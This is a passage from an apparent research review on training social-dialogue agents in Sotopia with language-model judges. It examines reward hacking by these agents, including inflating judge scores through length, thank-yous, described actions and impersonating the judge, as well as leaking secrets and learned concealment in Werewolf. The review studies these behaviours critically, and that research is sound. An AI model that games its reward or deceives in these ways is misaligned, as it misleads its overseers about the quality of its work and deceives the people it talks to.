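Among these methods, only OMAR and TSR include secrets and social rules in the reward, and neither publishes a secret score for its agents. Sotopia-π and Sotopia-RL publish the norm scores but don't train on them.

| Method | What receives the reward | Scores in the reward | Scores in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | A character's lines in a whole conversation, kept or discarded | Goal | All seven |
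| SDPO, Kong and colleagues | A pair of segments | None directly; the goal score decides which conversations need correcting | Goal, relationship |
| AMPO, Wang, Li and colleagues | One reply and its reasoning | Goal | Goal, overall |
| Sotopia-RL | One line | Goal, relationship, knowledge | All seven |
| *SAVOIR* | One line, through simulated continuations | Goal, relationship, knowledge | Goal, overall |
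| OMAR, Jiang and colleagues | A whole conversation | All seven | Five, without secret and financial benefits |
| TSR, August 2026 | One strategy and one line | Goal, with deductions from the strategy's points for expected harm to the other six | Goal, overall, and relationship in one test |
| SocialRL | Every turn of a whole conversation | Final goal success and six process scores | Goal, relationship |

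## What happens when the judge's score becomes the training target

All of these methods train on a language model's judgment of the conversation, whether they use it to select conversations, label single lines or score the ending. GPT-4's goal scores tracked human scores fairly well in the 2023 validation, but the agents in that study had never trained on GPT-4's scores. Training shifts the conversations being scored toward whatever raises the score.

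### How a good judge goes wrong

Suppose a judge adds 2 undeserved points to the goal score whenever a character ends by thanking the other for agreeing, even if the other has not agreed. If one conversation in a hundred ends that way, the flaw raises the average score by 0.02 and barely changes the correlation with human ratings, so a validation study would almost certainly miss it.

If Sophia says only that she will think about sharing the blanket and Naomi warmly thanks her for agreeing, the judge scores the conversation well, so training Naomi on that score makes the ending more likely. Once 90% of Naomi's conversations end with thanks, the judge overrates her by 1.8 points on average. Correlation might still not reveal the problem, because nearly every conversation gets the same 2 extra points.

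Random errors in the judge's scores do less harm than a consistent bias, such as overrating conversations that contain thank-yous, because a policy can learn to exploit the bias. Suppose the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's scores then correlate with true quality at 0.89. If a filter keeps conversations that the judge scored 3 points above average, their true quality is on average only 2.4 points above it, because the filter also selects for errors in their favor. This wastes some training data, but the policy can't learn to reproduce random errors.

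A judge can also be unreliable without any training against it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, researchers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Agreement on a few dozen items is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, and the human studies of trained Sotopia agents are about that size.

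### People and GPT-4 on the same 28 conversations

In the Sotopia-π study, Wang, Yu and colleagues had people rate 28 conversations for each agent, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner. The raters were 30 workers recruited through Prolific and four internal annotators. Two people rated each conversation without knowing which character was the agent under test. When they disagreed strongly, for instance by more than 5 points on the goal score, the researchers discarded the ratings and collected new ones, which happened with about a fifth of the data.

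GPT-4 scored the same conversations. The gap is its average goal score minus the human average.

| Agent | GPT-4 as judge | People | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
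| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 | – |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Training raised the judge's average score by 2.46 points and the human average by 1.40, so the gain in human ratings was a little under 60% of the gain in the judge's. The two differed proportionally more in the comparison with GPT-4, which the fully trained agent trailed by 0.18 points in the judge's scores and 0.96 in the human ratings.

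Most of the extra gap between the judge's scores and human scores appeared during behaviour cloning. Self-reinforcement after cloning raised the judge's score by 0.89 and the human score by 0.74, a small difference for a step that trains an agent on its own highest-scoring conversations. The cloning data was also filtered by GPT-4's scores, but cloning taught Mistral to talk like GPT-4 as well, and judging models tend to favour familiar text. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the gap for GPT-4 itself was only 0.64. Perhaps Mistral picked up GPT-4's style more easily than its skill, and the judge rewarded the style.

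When GPT-4 was the agent, human raters gave it 5.25 for achieving its goal and its partner 3.64. The fully trained agent got 4.29 and its partner 5.55. Wang, Yu and colleagues interpret the partner's higher scores as a sign that the two sides more often reached agreements that suited both. But the trained agent may instead have learned to be agreeable and conceded more than GPT-4 would have, and the judge may have wrongly scored pleasant agreements as success.

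GPT-4's overall score exceeded people's by 0.84 before training and 0.85 after it, but the gap changed on individual dimensions. On believability it shrank from 3.00 to 1.91, because people found the trained agent much more natural and GPT-4 had already scored the untrained one highly. The gap grew by 1.06 on goal, the score used to select the training data, and by 0.82 on knowledge, which was not used in the selection. GPT-4's knowledge scores rose with training while people's fell slightly.

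The samples are small. The improvement in human goal ratings narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and Wang, Yu and colleagues did not test whether the growth of the gap was significant. If the judge and the raters typically differ by about 2 points on a single conversation, the gap's rise of 1.06 is roughly twice its standard error, which is suggestive. The fall in correlation to 0.58 is harder to interpret, since with 28 conversations the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.78.

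In the 2023 validation, GPT-4 overrated GPT-3.5's goal completion by 1.3 points, even though nobody had trained GPT-3.5 on Sotopia scores. A gap of 1.42 is therefore not proof of training against the judge. The growth of the gap within one study, on the same scenarios and with the same raters and partner, is better evidence.

### Sotopia-RL under five judges

Yu and colleagues argue that Sotopia-RL's gains do not come from reward hacking. They would count a gain as reward hacking if it depended on a single partner or judge, or if it did not carry over to people, and they tested for all three.

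In the test with other judges, the partner was always the behaviour-cloned model. The table shows goal completion on Sotopia-hard, with the human ratings in the last row.

| Judge | Cloned model | Trained on goal alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 |
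| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 |
| People | – | 5.80 | 5.89 |

Every judging model ranks the agents in the same order. The combined reward's lead over the goal reward ranges from 0.56 to 0.90, and GPT-4o, which supplied the training labels, gives one of the smaller leads. This is good evidence that the agent hasn't just learned a quirk of GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence against a bias that all five models share. If they all score long, warm, well-organised replies highly, an agent that learns to produce such replies will do well under each model.

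Human raters gave the agent trained on all three scores a lead of only 0.09 points over the agent trained on the goal score alone. The gap between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was 1.41 points for the goal-only agent and 1.92 for the three-score agent. GPT-4o and people agreed more closely on the gain from the earlier step. Going from the Sotopia-π recipe to reinforcement learning on the goal score raised GPT-4o's average by 0.37 and the human average by 0.39.

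The benefit of the two extra scores may be real, even though the human comparison seems to show that only language models see it. The GPT-4o figures in that comparison are identical to its averages over all 140 test conversations, but people rated only 28 per agent, so the human and GPT-4o ratings probably cover different sets of conversations. In the Sotopia-π study, which has figures for both sets, GPT-4's average for the cloned agent was 0.43 lower on the 28 conversations than on all 140, and its average for the fully trained agent was 0.37 higher. Chance differences of that size could shrink a real gain of 0.60 to 0.09 without any reward hacking.

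The human study gives fairly weak support to both sides. It suggests that the combined reward did not make the agent much worse at reaching its goals, but it can't confirm that the reward made the agent better. It also can't show how much reinforcement learning added to behaviour cloning, because Yu and colleagues don't report the score that annotators gave the cloned model.

The raters were four internal annotators who first scored five practice conversations and then met to resolve their disagreements. This probably made their ratings more consistent, but it also taught them to interpret the scale the same way, so they could miss the same problems. They didn't know which method had produced which character, but they might have been able to guess because the trained agent wrote about twice as much per turn as its partner.

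The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's is the best result in the study. It was 0.674 for the Sotopia-π recipe, 0.754 for the goal reward and 0.866 for the combined reward, so it rose with training, whereas in Sotopia-π it had fallen. Even allowing for the small sample, a correlation of 0.866 makes it unlikely that GPT-4o can no longer tell a good conversation from a bad one. But the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4o added 2 points to every score, as the example with Naomi's thank-yous shows.

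### A harder test with other partners

Yu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the judge in their test with five partners, so they never changed the judge and the partner at the same time.

*SocialRL* retrained both agents and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. Sotopia-RL's small average lead over behaviour cloning in goal completion on the hard scenarios hides large differences between partners.

| Partner | Behaviour cloning | Sotopia-RL | Difference |
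|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 | 6.92 | +1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 | 4.68 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 | 4.43 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 | 4.34 | −0.77 |

With the weakest partner, Sotopia-RL's lead over the cloned model is larger than in the original test, even though the judge comes from a different company, so the judge doesn't seem to be the main problem. The lead disappears as the partner gets stronger, and with GPT-5.5 the cloned model does better. The pattern on all 90 scenarios is similar but less regular, with differences of +1.00, −0.03, +0.18 and −0.38.

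One plausible reading is that Sotopia-RL learned replies that work on an accommodating partner. Yu and colleagues count a gain that depends on the partner as reward hacking, even if every judge agrees that it happened. However, the retrained version may be worse than the original, and the scores vary by 0.3 to 0.5 points between repeated runs. Some of the skill also transfers to AgentSense, a separate benchmark built from film and television scripts, where Sotopia-RL reached its goal in 64.1% of conversations on average, compared with 61.8% for behaviour cloning.

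In both studies, people read transcripts of two models talking, and nobody talked to the agents themselves. This tests the judge but not the agents' effect on people. Yu and colleagues list conversations with people as future work, and warn that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

### Three times as many words

Training on three scores doubled the agent's words per turn and lengthened its conversations to an average of 19.6 turns. Assuming the agent took half the turns, it said about 270 words per conversation before reinforcement learning and about 750 afterwards.

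Yu and colleagues present the extra length as evidence against shortcut learning. It does rule out a collapse into stock phrases, but the agent may instead have learned that more text earns a higher score. Conversations averaged 19.6 turns against a limit of 20, so almost none ended before the environment cut them off. Some had presumably reached a natural end earlier. In one approved example from the instructions for human raters, Mia loses points for believability because her conversation kept winding down and then carrying on.

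The evidence is mixed on whether longer turns inflate GPT-4o's scores. The gap between its scores and people's stayed at about 1.4 when words per turn rose from 36 (the Sotopia-π recipe) to 52 (the goal reward), and widened to 1.9 only at 77. If length alone inflated the scores, the first increase should have widened the gap too. But three averages from small samples are too little evidence to decide, and nobody has published a check of whether GPT-4o overrates the longest conversations most.

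### What other dialogue models learned to do

In other work, length is one of the first things that models exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a policy trained with a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the judge learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, ask needless clarifying questions and reaffirm details that both speakers already knew. It also put alternative replies in parentheses, apparently so that the judge could choose among them. One version of the model produced implausible monologues. Another, which reasoned before replying, became excessively polite and accommodating.

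The researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, which led to new tricks. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but training with that judge would have cost too much. The tricks' weaker effect on Opus is only partly reassuring for Sotopia-RL. GPT-4o is a far stronger model than Qwen2.5-3B, but the policy trained against a much smaller reward model, not GPT-4o.

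A model's reward can also rise while its output gets worse. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model talk more like a person by rewarding it whenever a judging model took its replies for a person's. The reward kept rising, but the replies became strange. Strong general-purpose models were poor at telling human sentences from machine-written ones, so the researchers trained their own classifier to supply the reward.

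*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures the same divergence in mathematics, where correct answers are known. With a language model as the judge, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases after 30% of the training and in almost all cases after 60%. Training the models to debate in front of the judge reduced the hacking but improved peak accuracy only slightly.

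An agent could exploit Sotopia in a similar way, because the environment never checks the physical actions that characters describe. The agent playing Naomi could write that she spreads the blanket over them both while Sophia smiles gratefully. A careful judge should ignore the smile, since only Sophia's player can decide that she smiles. No published study of a trained Sotopia agent reports finding this behaviour or looking for it.

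### One reward at the end

Reward hacking was severe in OMAR, where the only reward comes at the end of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues explain that a poor line in the middle can get a high advantage if the conversation ends well. If Naomi had opened by reciting her instructions and still won half the blanket, the recitation would have received some of the credit.

The problem is worse in Werewolf, a hidden-role game also used to train a model. One team always wins, so even when both teams play badly, every line from the winning team earns a positive reward. In Sotopia, two incoherent characters should both get low scores.

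Without countermeasures, training failed easily and produced little of value. Jiang and colleagues used three:

- They began with supervised training on good conversations, so that reinforcement learning started from a model that already spoke sensibly and followed the format.
- GPT-5 checked every line for naturalness, some sign of reasoning, the correct format, and faults such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages. A line that failed got a turn-level reward of 0, whatever the outcome of the conversation.
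- They stopped training when hacking became severe, when many lines failed the check, or when the entropy of the policy kept rising. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible words, and a steady rise is a sign of instability.

Starting with supervised training limits how bad the first conversations are. Early stopping limits how far the agent can drift, but only if somebody can see the drift. Both are sensible precautions, but neither removes the incentive for reward hacking.

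The filter deals with the cause more directly, because it stops a bad line from getting credit for a good ending. But setting the reward to 0 is a blunt way to do this. It correctly removes the credit from a failed line that would have had an advantage of 2.9, but it also removes the penalty from a failed line that might have had an advantage of −2 because the conversation went badly.

The filter also targets gibberish, so it can miss a fluent thank-you that the judge scores too highly. GPT-5 ran the filter, supplied the final reward and scored the evaluation, so a flattering line that gets past it at one stage will probably get past it at the other two. Jiang and colleagues say that reward hacking remains a significant challenge, particularly in long conversations.

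### Pass or fail

A popular remedy is to replace a score out of 10 with several yes-or-no questions. The pass-or-fail criteria in *SocialRL* are the most developed version of this for Sotopia. The argument is that a yes-or-no answer is more stable than a number on a vague scale, and that a person can read the criteria and see why a line earned its reward.

Both claims are reasonable. Small edits to a dialogue can shift a judge's goal score, but they less easily change the answer to a question such as whether Ethan proposed a time limit. The criteria for turn quality also include being concise and free of padding, which discourages long replies, and Sotopia-RL's reward has no comparable criterion.

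The strict test for the goal requires a clear commitment from the other character, so a polite "That sounds nice" counts as failure. Naomi would get nothing for thanking Sophia, because Sophia never agreed. If agreeable conversations are what misled GPT-4 in Sotopia-π, this rule should help a good deal. However, an agent that lied to get a yes would still pass.

The judging model sees each line before it writes the criteria for scoring it. A single request contains the line, and in the same answer the model writes the criteria, marks the line against them and sets the weights of the six scores. If a line sounds impressive, the model can easily write criteria that the line happens to meet. Having the model write the criteria from the conversation so far, before it sees the line, would remove this problem but require an extra request.

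*SocialRL* partly separates training from testing by using different judge models for each. Its automatic scores correlated highly with human ratings, but that check doesn't compare the judge's average with the human average or separate conversations from before and after training. It would therefore miss a judge that overrates every trained agent by the same amount.

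## Whether goal success is bought with leaked secrets and broken rules

The worry about training agents on goal success rests on three premises:

1. In some episodes, a character can do better on its goal by leaking a secret or breaking a social rule.
2. The reward pays for goal success and charges little or nothing for the leak or the broken rule.
3. Training is good enough at raising the reward to find such episodes and exploit them.

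If all three premises are true, part of trained agents' goal success probably comes from bad conduct. The premises don't establish how large that part is, because an agent can leak more and succeed more without the leaks causing the success. Few norm scores have been published, mostly in appendices, but they provide some evidence on each premise.

### Do goals and norms conflict in Sotopia?

A character's secret usually has nothing to do with their goal, so in most episodes the two probably don't conflict. In the example where Sam wants Mia to join a weekend trip, his secret is that he gives money to charity. Telling her would barely help him and would harm nobody.

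In some episodes, a character's goal does conflict with keeping secrets or following social rules. Haggling is the obvious case. In the phone sale that Zhou and colleagues describe, the human buyer defends a bid of $400 by suggesting, without evidence, that the phones may not be new and that somebody may have tampered with the parts. The remark is useful for getting a low price, but a strict judge could easily call it an insult. Other conflicts come from the task itself, as when each character must reveal a secret of their own without giving away whose it is.

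The 2023 comparison between people and GPT-4 looks like good evidence that achieving goals conflicts with following social rules. On the hard tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge, people talking to GPT-4 scored 5.95 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85, but the people lost 0.60 points on social rules and GPT-4 lost none.

But people talking to other people did slightly better on the goal (6.15) and lost only 0.10 on social rules, so the first group's goal score could be reached with little rule-breaking. The −0.60 may also come from very few conversations, since over 40 episodes it totals 24 points, which three serious violations could account for. Zhou and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in goal completion but not in social rules.

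The human ratings followed a more regular pattern. The average goal score was 5.25 for GPT-4, 6.05 for people talking to people and 6.53 for people talking to GPT-4, and deductions for breaking social rules rose in the same order. We would expect this if breaking rules helped speakers reach their goals, though three averages could fall in that order by chance.

Comparing models gives the opposite result. Human raters gave GPT-4 7.30 for goal completion and Llama 2 4.27, and took almost twice as many points off Llama 2 for breaking social rules. Many Sotopia goals depend on the other character's consent, and a character who offends people is less likely to get it. The scores for secrets show no clear order, at −0.27 for GPT-4, −0.18 for GPT-3.5 and −0.37 for Llama 2.

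Agents achieve their goals by leaking secrets or breaking rules in a minority of episodes. Among weak agents, good conduct and goal success mostly rise together. A conflict between the two should matter more once agents stop making clumsy mistakes.

### What the reward pays for

The second premise is true of Sotopia-π and Sotopia-RL by design, since neither uses the norm scores in training.

Yu and colleagues' general formula allows for all seven scores, but they used only goal completion, relationship and knowledge. They chose relationship and knowledge because these two helped most with goal completion, and they rejected believability because it didn't. By the same criterion, they would have rejected a norm score that protected secrets at some cost to the goal. They write in their ethics statement that the research aims at agents that "adhere strictly to confidentiality and social norms",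 but the reward measures neither.

The reward penalizes some bad conduct indirectly, because an agent that insults its partner should lose relationship points. But a leak can increase the reward, as in the invented case where Donovan's confession to Noah raised his relationship score.

### The fall in the secret score

The main evidence for the third premise is in the appendix of the Sotopia-RL paper. The agent trained on three scores had higher goal completion on all 90 scenarios than the cloned model (8.57 versus 7.80), but a lower secret score (−0.61 versus −0.09).

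The next table compares that agent with others from the same paper. GPT-4o is the judge and the cloned model is the partner throughout. The goal's share is its weight in the reward. The paper lists the unequal weights as ratios, which are assumed here to follow the order in which it names the scores (goal, knowledge, relationship).

| Reward | Goal's share | Goal, all scenarios | Secret, all scenarios | Social rules, all scenarios | Secret, hard scenarios |
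|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned model) | – | 7.80 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Goal alone | 100% | 8.11 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Relationship alone | 0% | 8.33 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Knowledge alone | 0% | 7.76 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 33% | 8.57 | −0.61 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| Three scores, goal doubled | 50% | 8.12 | −1.31 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Three scores, knowledge doubled | 25% | 8.45 | −1.18 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
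| Three scores, relationship doubled | 25% | 8.35 | −0.74 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| Three scores and believability | 25% | 7.11 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The overall score hides the loss. It rose from 3.55 to 3.94, so the seven scores gained 2.76 points in total:

believability 0.00 + relationship 0.73 + knowledge 1.44 + secret −0.52 + social rules −0.02 + financial 0.36 + goal 0.77 = 2.76

More than half of the gain comes from the knowledge score. The secret score took 0.52 off the total but only 0.07 off the average, so a reader who saw only the overall score would not notice the leaks. The agent trained on relationship alone hardly leaks at all, but its overall score of 3.91 ranks it 0.03 below the leaky agent.

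Yu and colleagues tested statistical significance only for goal completion, not for the fall in the secret-keeping score. With 90 scenarios and two pairs of characters each, there should be 180 conversations, so an average of −0.61 means a total loss of about 110 points. The assumption least favourable to a real effect is that every leak cost the full 10 points, because a few big losses make the average noisiest. Even under that assumption, the difference from the cloned model is about 2.7 times its standard error. This is fairly strong evidence that the fall is not chance, although leaks may cluster in a few scenarios, which would weaken it.

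The repeated result across four agents is more convincing than this calculation. Yu and colleagues trained the four on the three scores with different weights. On both test sets, all four have lower secret scores than any of the ten other agents in the two tables. One unlucky run can't explain this pattern, though the four agents could share an error because they have the same training data and the same judge.

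The social rules score changed much less. With equal weights, it fell from −0.06 to −0.08 on all scenarios and didn't change on the hard ones. It fell clearly only when the goal or knowledge counted double, to −0.28 and −0.33 respectively. GPT-4 judged rule-breaking very leniently in 2023, so the true losses may be larger. The four annotators in Sotopia-RL's human study scored goal completion, so no published human rating covers whether these agents leak secrets or break rules.

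### How many leaks, and what they could have bought

An average of −0.61 can describe very different agents:

| Points lost per leak | Conversations with a leak | Share of the 180 | Most that the leaks could add to the goal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 6% | 17% |
| 5 | 22 | 12% | 35% |
| 2 | 55 | 31% | 87% |

The last column is a rough upper limit. The cloned model averaged 7.80 out of 10 on the goal, so a leak in an ordinary conversation could add at most 2.2 points. The 0.77 gain totals 139 points over 180 conversations. Eleven leaks could account for about 24 of those points, and 55 leaks for about 121.

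The limit on how much of the gain leaks could explain is higher if the agent reveals secrets mainly when it is losing. Eleven leaks that each raised a goal score from 2 to 10 would supply 88 of the 139 points. The published averages don't show whether the conversations with leaks were the successful ones, as they would have to be if leaking caused the success. Leaks that were rare and serious probably explain a small part of the gain, while frequent, slight leaks could explain most of it, though each would matter less.

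Two other comparisons make it unlikely that leaking secrets contributed much to goal success. The agent trained on relationship alone gained 0.53 on the goal without leaking, more than two thirds of the three-score agent's gain. Among the four agents that leaked, the one that leaked least (−0.61) has the highest goal score, and the one that leaked most (−1.31) has the lowest.

All four agents also leaked secrets less often on the hard scenarios. If an agent leaked secrets to win difficult arguments, it should leak more often there. Personal secrets may rarely come up in the hard scenarios, but this would have to be true of all or nearly all 14 to explain the result.

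### Why pressure on the goal is not the cause

If rewarding goal success makes agents leak secrets, the effect should be clearest in the agent trained on the goal reward alone, because no other reward discouraged leaks. Its secret score was −0.06 on all scenarios and 0.00 on the hard ones, no worse than the cloned model's.

Agents leaked secrets when the reward combined the three scores, whatever the proportions, and didn't leak when the goal had all the weight. The agent whose goal weight was doubled leaked twice as much as the one with equal weights. But if pressure on the goal caused leaking, leaks should increase steadily with the goal's share, and they don't.

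Goal completion stays between 8.12 and 8.57 on all scenarios as the weights change, but the loss on secrets more than doubles from one set of weights to another. Yu and colleagues write in their main text that the choice of weights has little effect on performance, which is roughly true of goal completion but not of secrets.

### Possible explanations

Talking more doesn't explain the three-score agent's leaks well. It said nearly three times as many words per conversation as the cloned model, which gave it more chances to let something slip. But the number of turns can't be the reason, because the goal-only agent talked for nearly as many turns and kept its secrets. The number of words fits little better. The three-score agent said about 50% more than the goal-only agent's roughly 500 words per conversation, but lost ten times as many points on secrecy.

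A better explanation is that the reward favours lines that do several things at once. An agent rewarded only for relationship can be kind, and one rewarded only for knowledge can ask questions. An agent rewarded for both and for its goal scores highest with a line that is warm, informative and persuasive, and confiding something personal is all three. This would explain why no single score caused leaks but every combination of the three did.

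One of the paper's examples shows this style, though not a leak. The trained agent plays Micah, a pharmacist at a support group, and his goal is to advise Giselle about social anxiety. After sensible advice about starting with small steps, he adds that he loves dressing up his dog and finds it therapeutic. Giselle replies warmly and asks for more. The example doesn't include Micah's profile, so the dog may be public knowledge. But an agent that has learned to add personal details to its advice will sometimes share one it should keep secret.

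Revealing a secret can also lead a partner to reveal secrets. When Wang, Yu and colleagues gave models the task of revealing a secret without admitting whose it was, GPT-4 presented its own as a story about somebody else, and its GPT-3.5 partner then started to reveal secrets in the same way. Confessing first may therefore be a reasonable way for an agent to learn something new. But the agent trained on knowledge alone had the highest knowledge score of all (6.42) with almost no leaks, so confessing isn't the only method and probably isn't the best one.

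That odd task can't explain the whole fall. If it is one of the 90 scenarios, only two of the 180 conversations use it, and two full leaks would account for 20 of the 110 points.

The judge may also have mistaken frankness for leaking, which would make the −0.61 much less worrying. The secret score also covers hidden intentions, so under a literal reading the trained agent could lose points for stating its wishes openly, as Naomi does with the blanket. But the goal-only agent presumably stated its wishes too, and GPT-4o took almost nothing off its score.

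A different study did not find the problem. When Jiang and colleagues tested a Sotopia-RL agent with GPT-5 as the judge, its secret score was close to zero, like those of the other models. An average of −0.61 would only loosely fit that description. Their conversations allowed five turns per character, about half as many as the Sotopia-RL agent usually took, and the partner was the untrained Qwen model. The leaks may come late in a conversation or need a partner that responds in kind, or GPT-5 and GPT-4o may disagree about what a leak is.

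The choice of partner affects the scores that Yu and colleagues don't report. They give only the goal and overall scores for their test with five partners, but the total of the other six can be calculated from those two. With the cloned model as the partner, the three-score agent's total on those six is 3.4 points higher than the cloned model's. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, it is 0.9 points lower. Leaked secrets may account for some of the drop, or the gains in relationship and knowledge may have disappeared.

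The explanation that best fits all of this is that some lines serve several scores at once. This is a conjecture, and nobody has published the leaked lines that would confirm it.

### Fewer broken rules after training on goals

The results of Sotopia-π point the other way. Wang, Yu and colleagues selected conversations by the goal score alone, so their agent should be a clear case of goals at the expense of norms. Human raters thought that it behaved much better than the model it started from:

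| Agent | Goal (people) | Social rules (people) | Social rules (GPT-4, same conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 2.89 | −1.57 | −0.46 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.32 | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 3.55 | −0.61 | 0.00 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 4.29 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 5.25 | −0.21 | −0.04 |

The improvement in the social rules score from −1.57 to −0.46 is statistically significant (p = 0.004), although each average covers only 28 conversations. It is also one of the few social rules results for a trained agent that come from human ratings.

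Part of the reason must be that the agent learned from GPT-4, which breaks few rules. But self-reinforcement alone also helped, and there Mistral learned only from its own best conversations. This is probably because rude conversations failed. If a character insults somebody and gets nothing, the filter for goal success discards the conversation, including the insult. The comparison of GPT-4 with Llama 2 also showed this agreement between goals and norms.

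The secrets score also improved, from −0.22 to 0.00 over all scenarios with GPT-4 as the judge. Human raters found no leaks in the 28 conversations of the fully trained agent, but they had found none in the untrained model's either, so their ratings could not show an improvement.

As Mistral's conduct improved, however, its GPT-3.5 partner behaved worse. The partner's score on social rules fell from −0.36 with the untrained model to −0.55 with the fully trained one, and it was −0.64 with GPT-4. A better model keeps the conversation going and argues harder, which may give the partner more opportunity to misbehave.

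Sotopia-π and Sotopia-RL don't really contradict each other, because they trained different models with different methods. Mistral-7B was a poor conversationalist, and most of the room for improvement in such a model is in manners. The cloned Qwen model already had a social-rules score of −0.06, so it had little to gain from politeness. Filtering can only select from what the model already says, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy step by step towards whatever scores well. An agent trained with reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to find leaks that raise its score.

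### The scenario about injuring a third person

Wang, Yu and colleagues also examined a task in which one character has a harmful goal, to injure a third person they dislike. The other character shares the dislike but wants to prevent violence. Each model played each role in nine conversations, and the researchers counted by hand how often the would-be attacker expressed an intention to carry out the attack. They also counted toxic words from a published list.

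| Agent playing the attacker | Went ahead with the plan | Toxic words per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 100% | 3.6 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 100% | 5.5 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 100% | 7.5 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |

The 44% is four of nine conversations. If the trained and untrained models really had the same rate, a split at least as uneven as four of nine against nine of nine would occur about 3% of the time. So the difference is probably real, but one scenario is little evidence about the other 89.

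Cloning alone made no difference to the plan and doubled the toxic words, and self-reinforcement alone was hardly better. Only the combination helped. The increase in toxic words may be partly due to length, since Mistral engaged with the conversation in only 22% of cases before training and so had little chance to use them. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the result as a sign that training on social goals can make a model safer without any training aimed at safety. That account does not easily explain why the two methods helped a great deal together but not separately.

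The attacker's goal was to injure somebody, so by dropping the plan the agent failed at its goal but avoided breaking a rule. However, it may have simply given in to its partner, who was arguing against violence. The high scores of its partners in the human study suggest that the fully trained agent tends to concede. It might also give in to someone who encouraged the attack, but this scenario has no such character.

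When playing the peacemaker, the same agent proposed 2.9 different alternatives to violence per conversation, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.2 for untrained Mistral. This result is easier to accept because a persuasive agent should offer alternatives, and doing so here is also good conduct.

### Tests of toxicity and moral judgement

Yu and colleagues recognized that an agent trained on goals might be easier to misuse, so they ran two standard safety tests on it. In the first, the model continues text that invites toxic language, and in the second, ETHICS, it answers common-sense moral questions.

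| Measure | Cloned model | Three-score agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a toxic continuation, harmless instructions | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a toxic continuation, hostile instructions | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correct on ETHICS, harmless instructions | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Correct on ETHICS, instructions meant to corrupt the model | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Training did no harm on the moral questions, and it lowered toxicity under harmless instructions. But neither test measures whether the model leaks secrets or lies. No one in them has a secret to keep, and a confession or a false claim about a rival buyer contains no toxic language. The moral questions test whether the model can recognise wrongdoing, not whether it avoids wrongdoing that would help it reach its goal. An agent could answer every question correctly and still confess Donovan's crime to win an argument about a film.

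Both models' scores fell from 86% to about 40% under hostile instructions, so their moral answers depend heavily on what the instructions ask for. Reinforcement learning neither caused nor fixed this weakness.

### When lying is the broken rule

The norm scores can't measure how often trained agents lie, but studies that look for deception directly give some idea of what to expect.

*AI-LieDar* tests models in scenarios where being useful conflicts with being truthful. The models coped well in many scenarios but still lied in some morally charged ones. Telling them to be truthful reduced the risk without removing it, and stronger models responded more to such instructions. Removing the motive to lie made a large difference. A reward for closing the deal is also a kind of motive to lie, though it acts through training instead of instructions. None of the models in the study had trained on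 Sotopia's scores, which limits the comparison.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves try to survive the villagers' votes, so training could have taught it to deceive. Players on the winning side earned 1 and the losers 0, with a deduction for early elimination. After training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived had hidden their identity in 59% of cases and steered votes against innocent players in 43%, compared with 35% and 26% for those who were eliminated.

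Lying is part of Werewolf, so it broke no rules. The example still supports the third premise. When concealment wins and the reward depends only on winning, training improves a model's results in a game of concealment. The Werewolf results don't show whether a model trained this way would also use concealment in a sale.

*HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) presents a related simulation, in which AI agents deal with users and software tools, and reports substantial safety risks in every category it covers and at every stage of an interaction. The paper advises against training directly on the simulation because models could learn to exploit its scoring. It also notes that simulated users can't fully replace real ones, so a good result in the simulation doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

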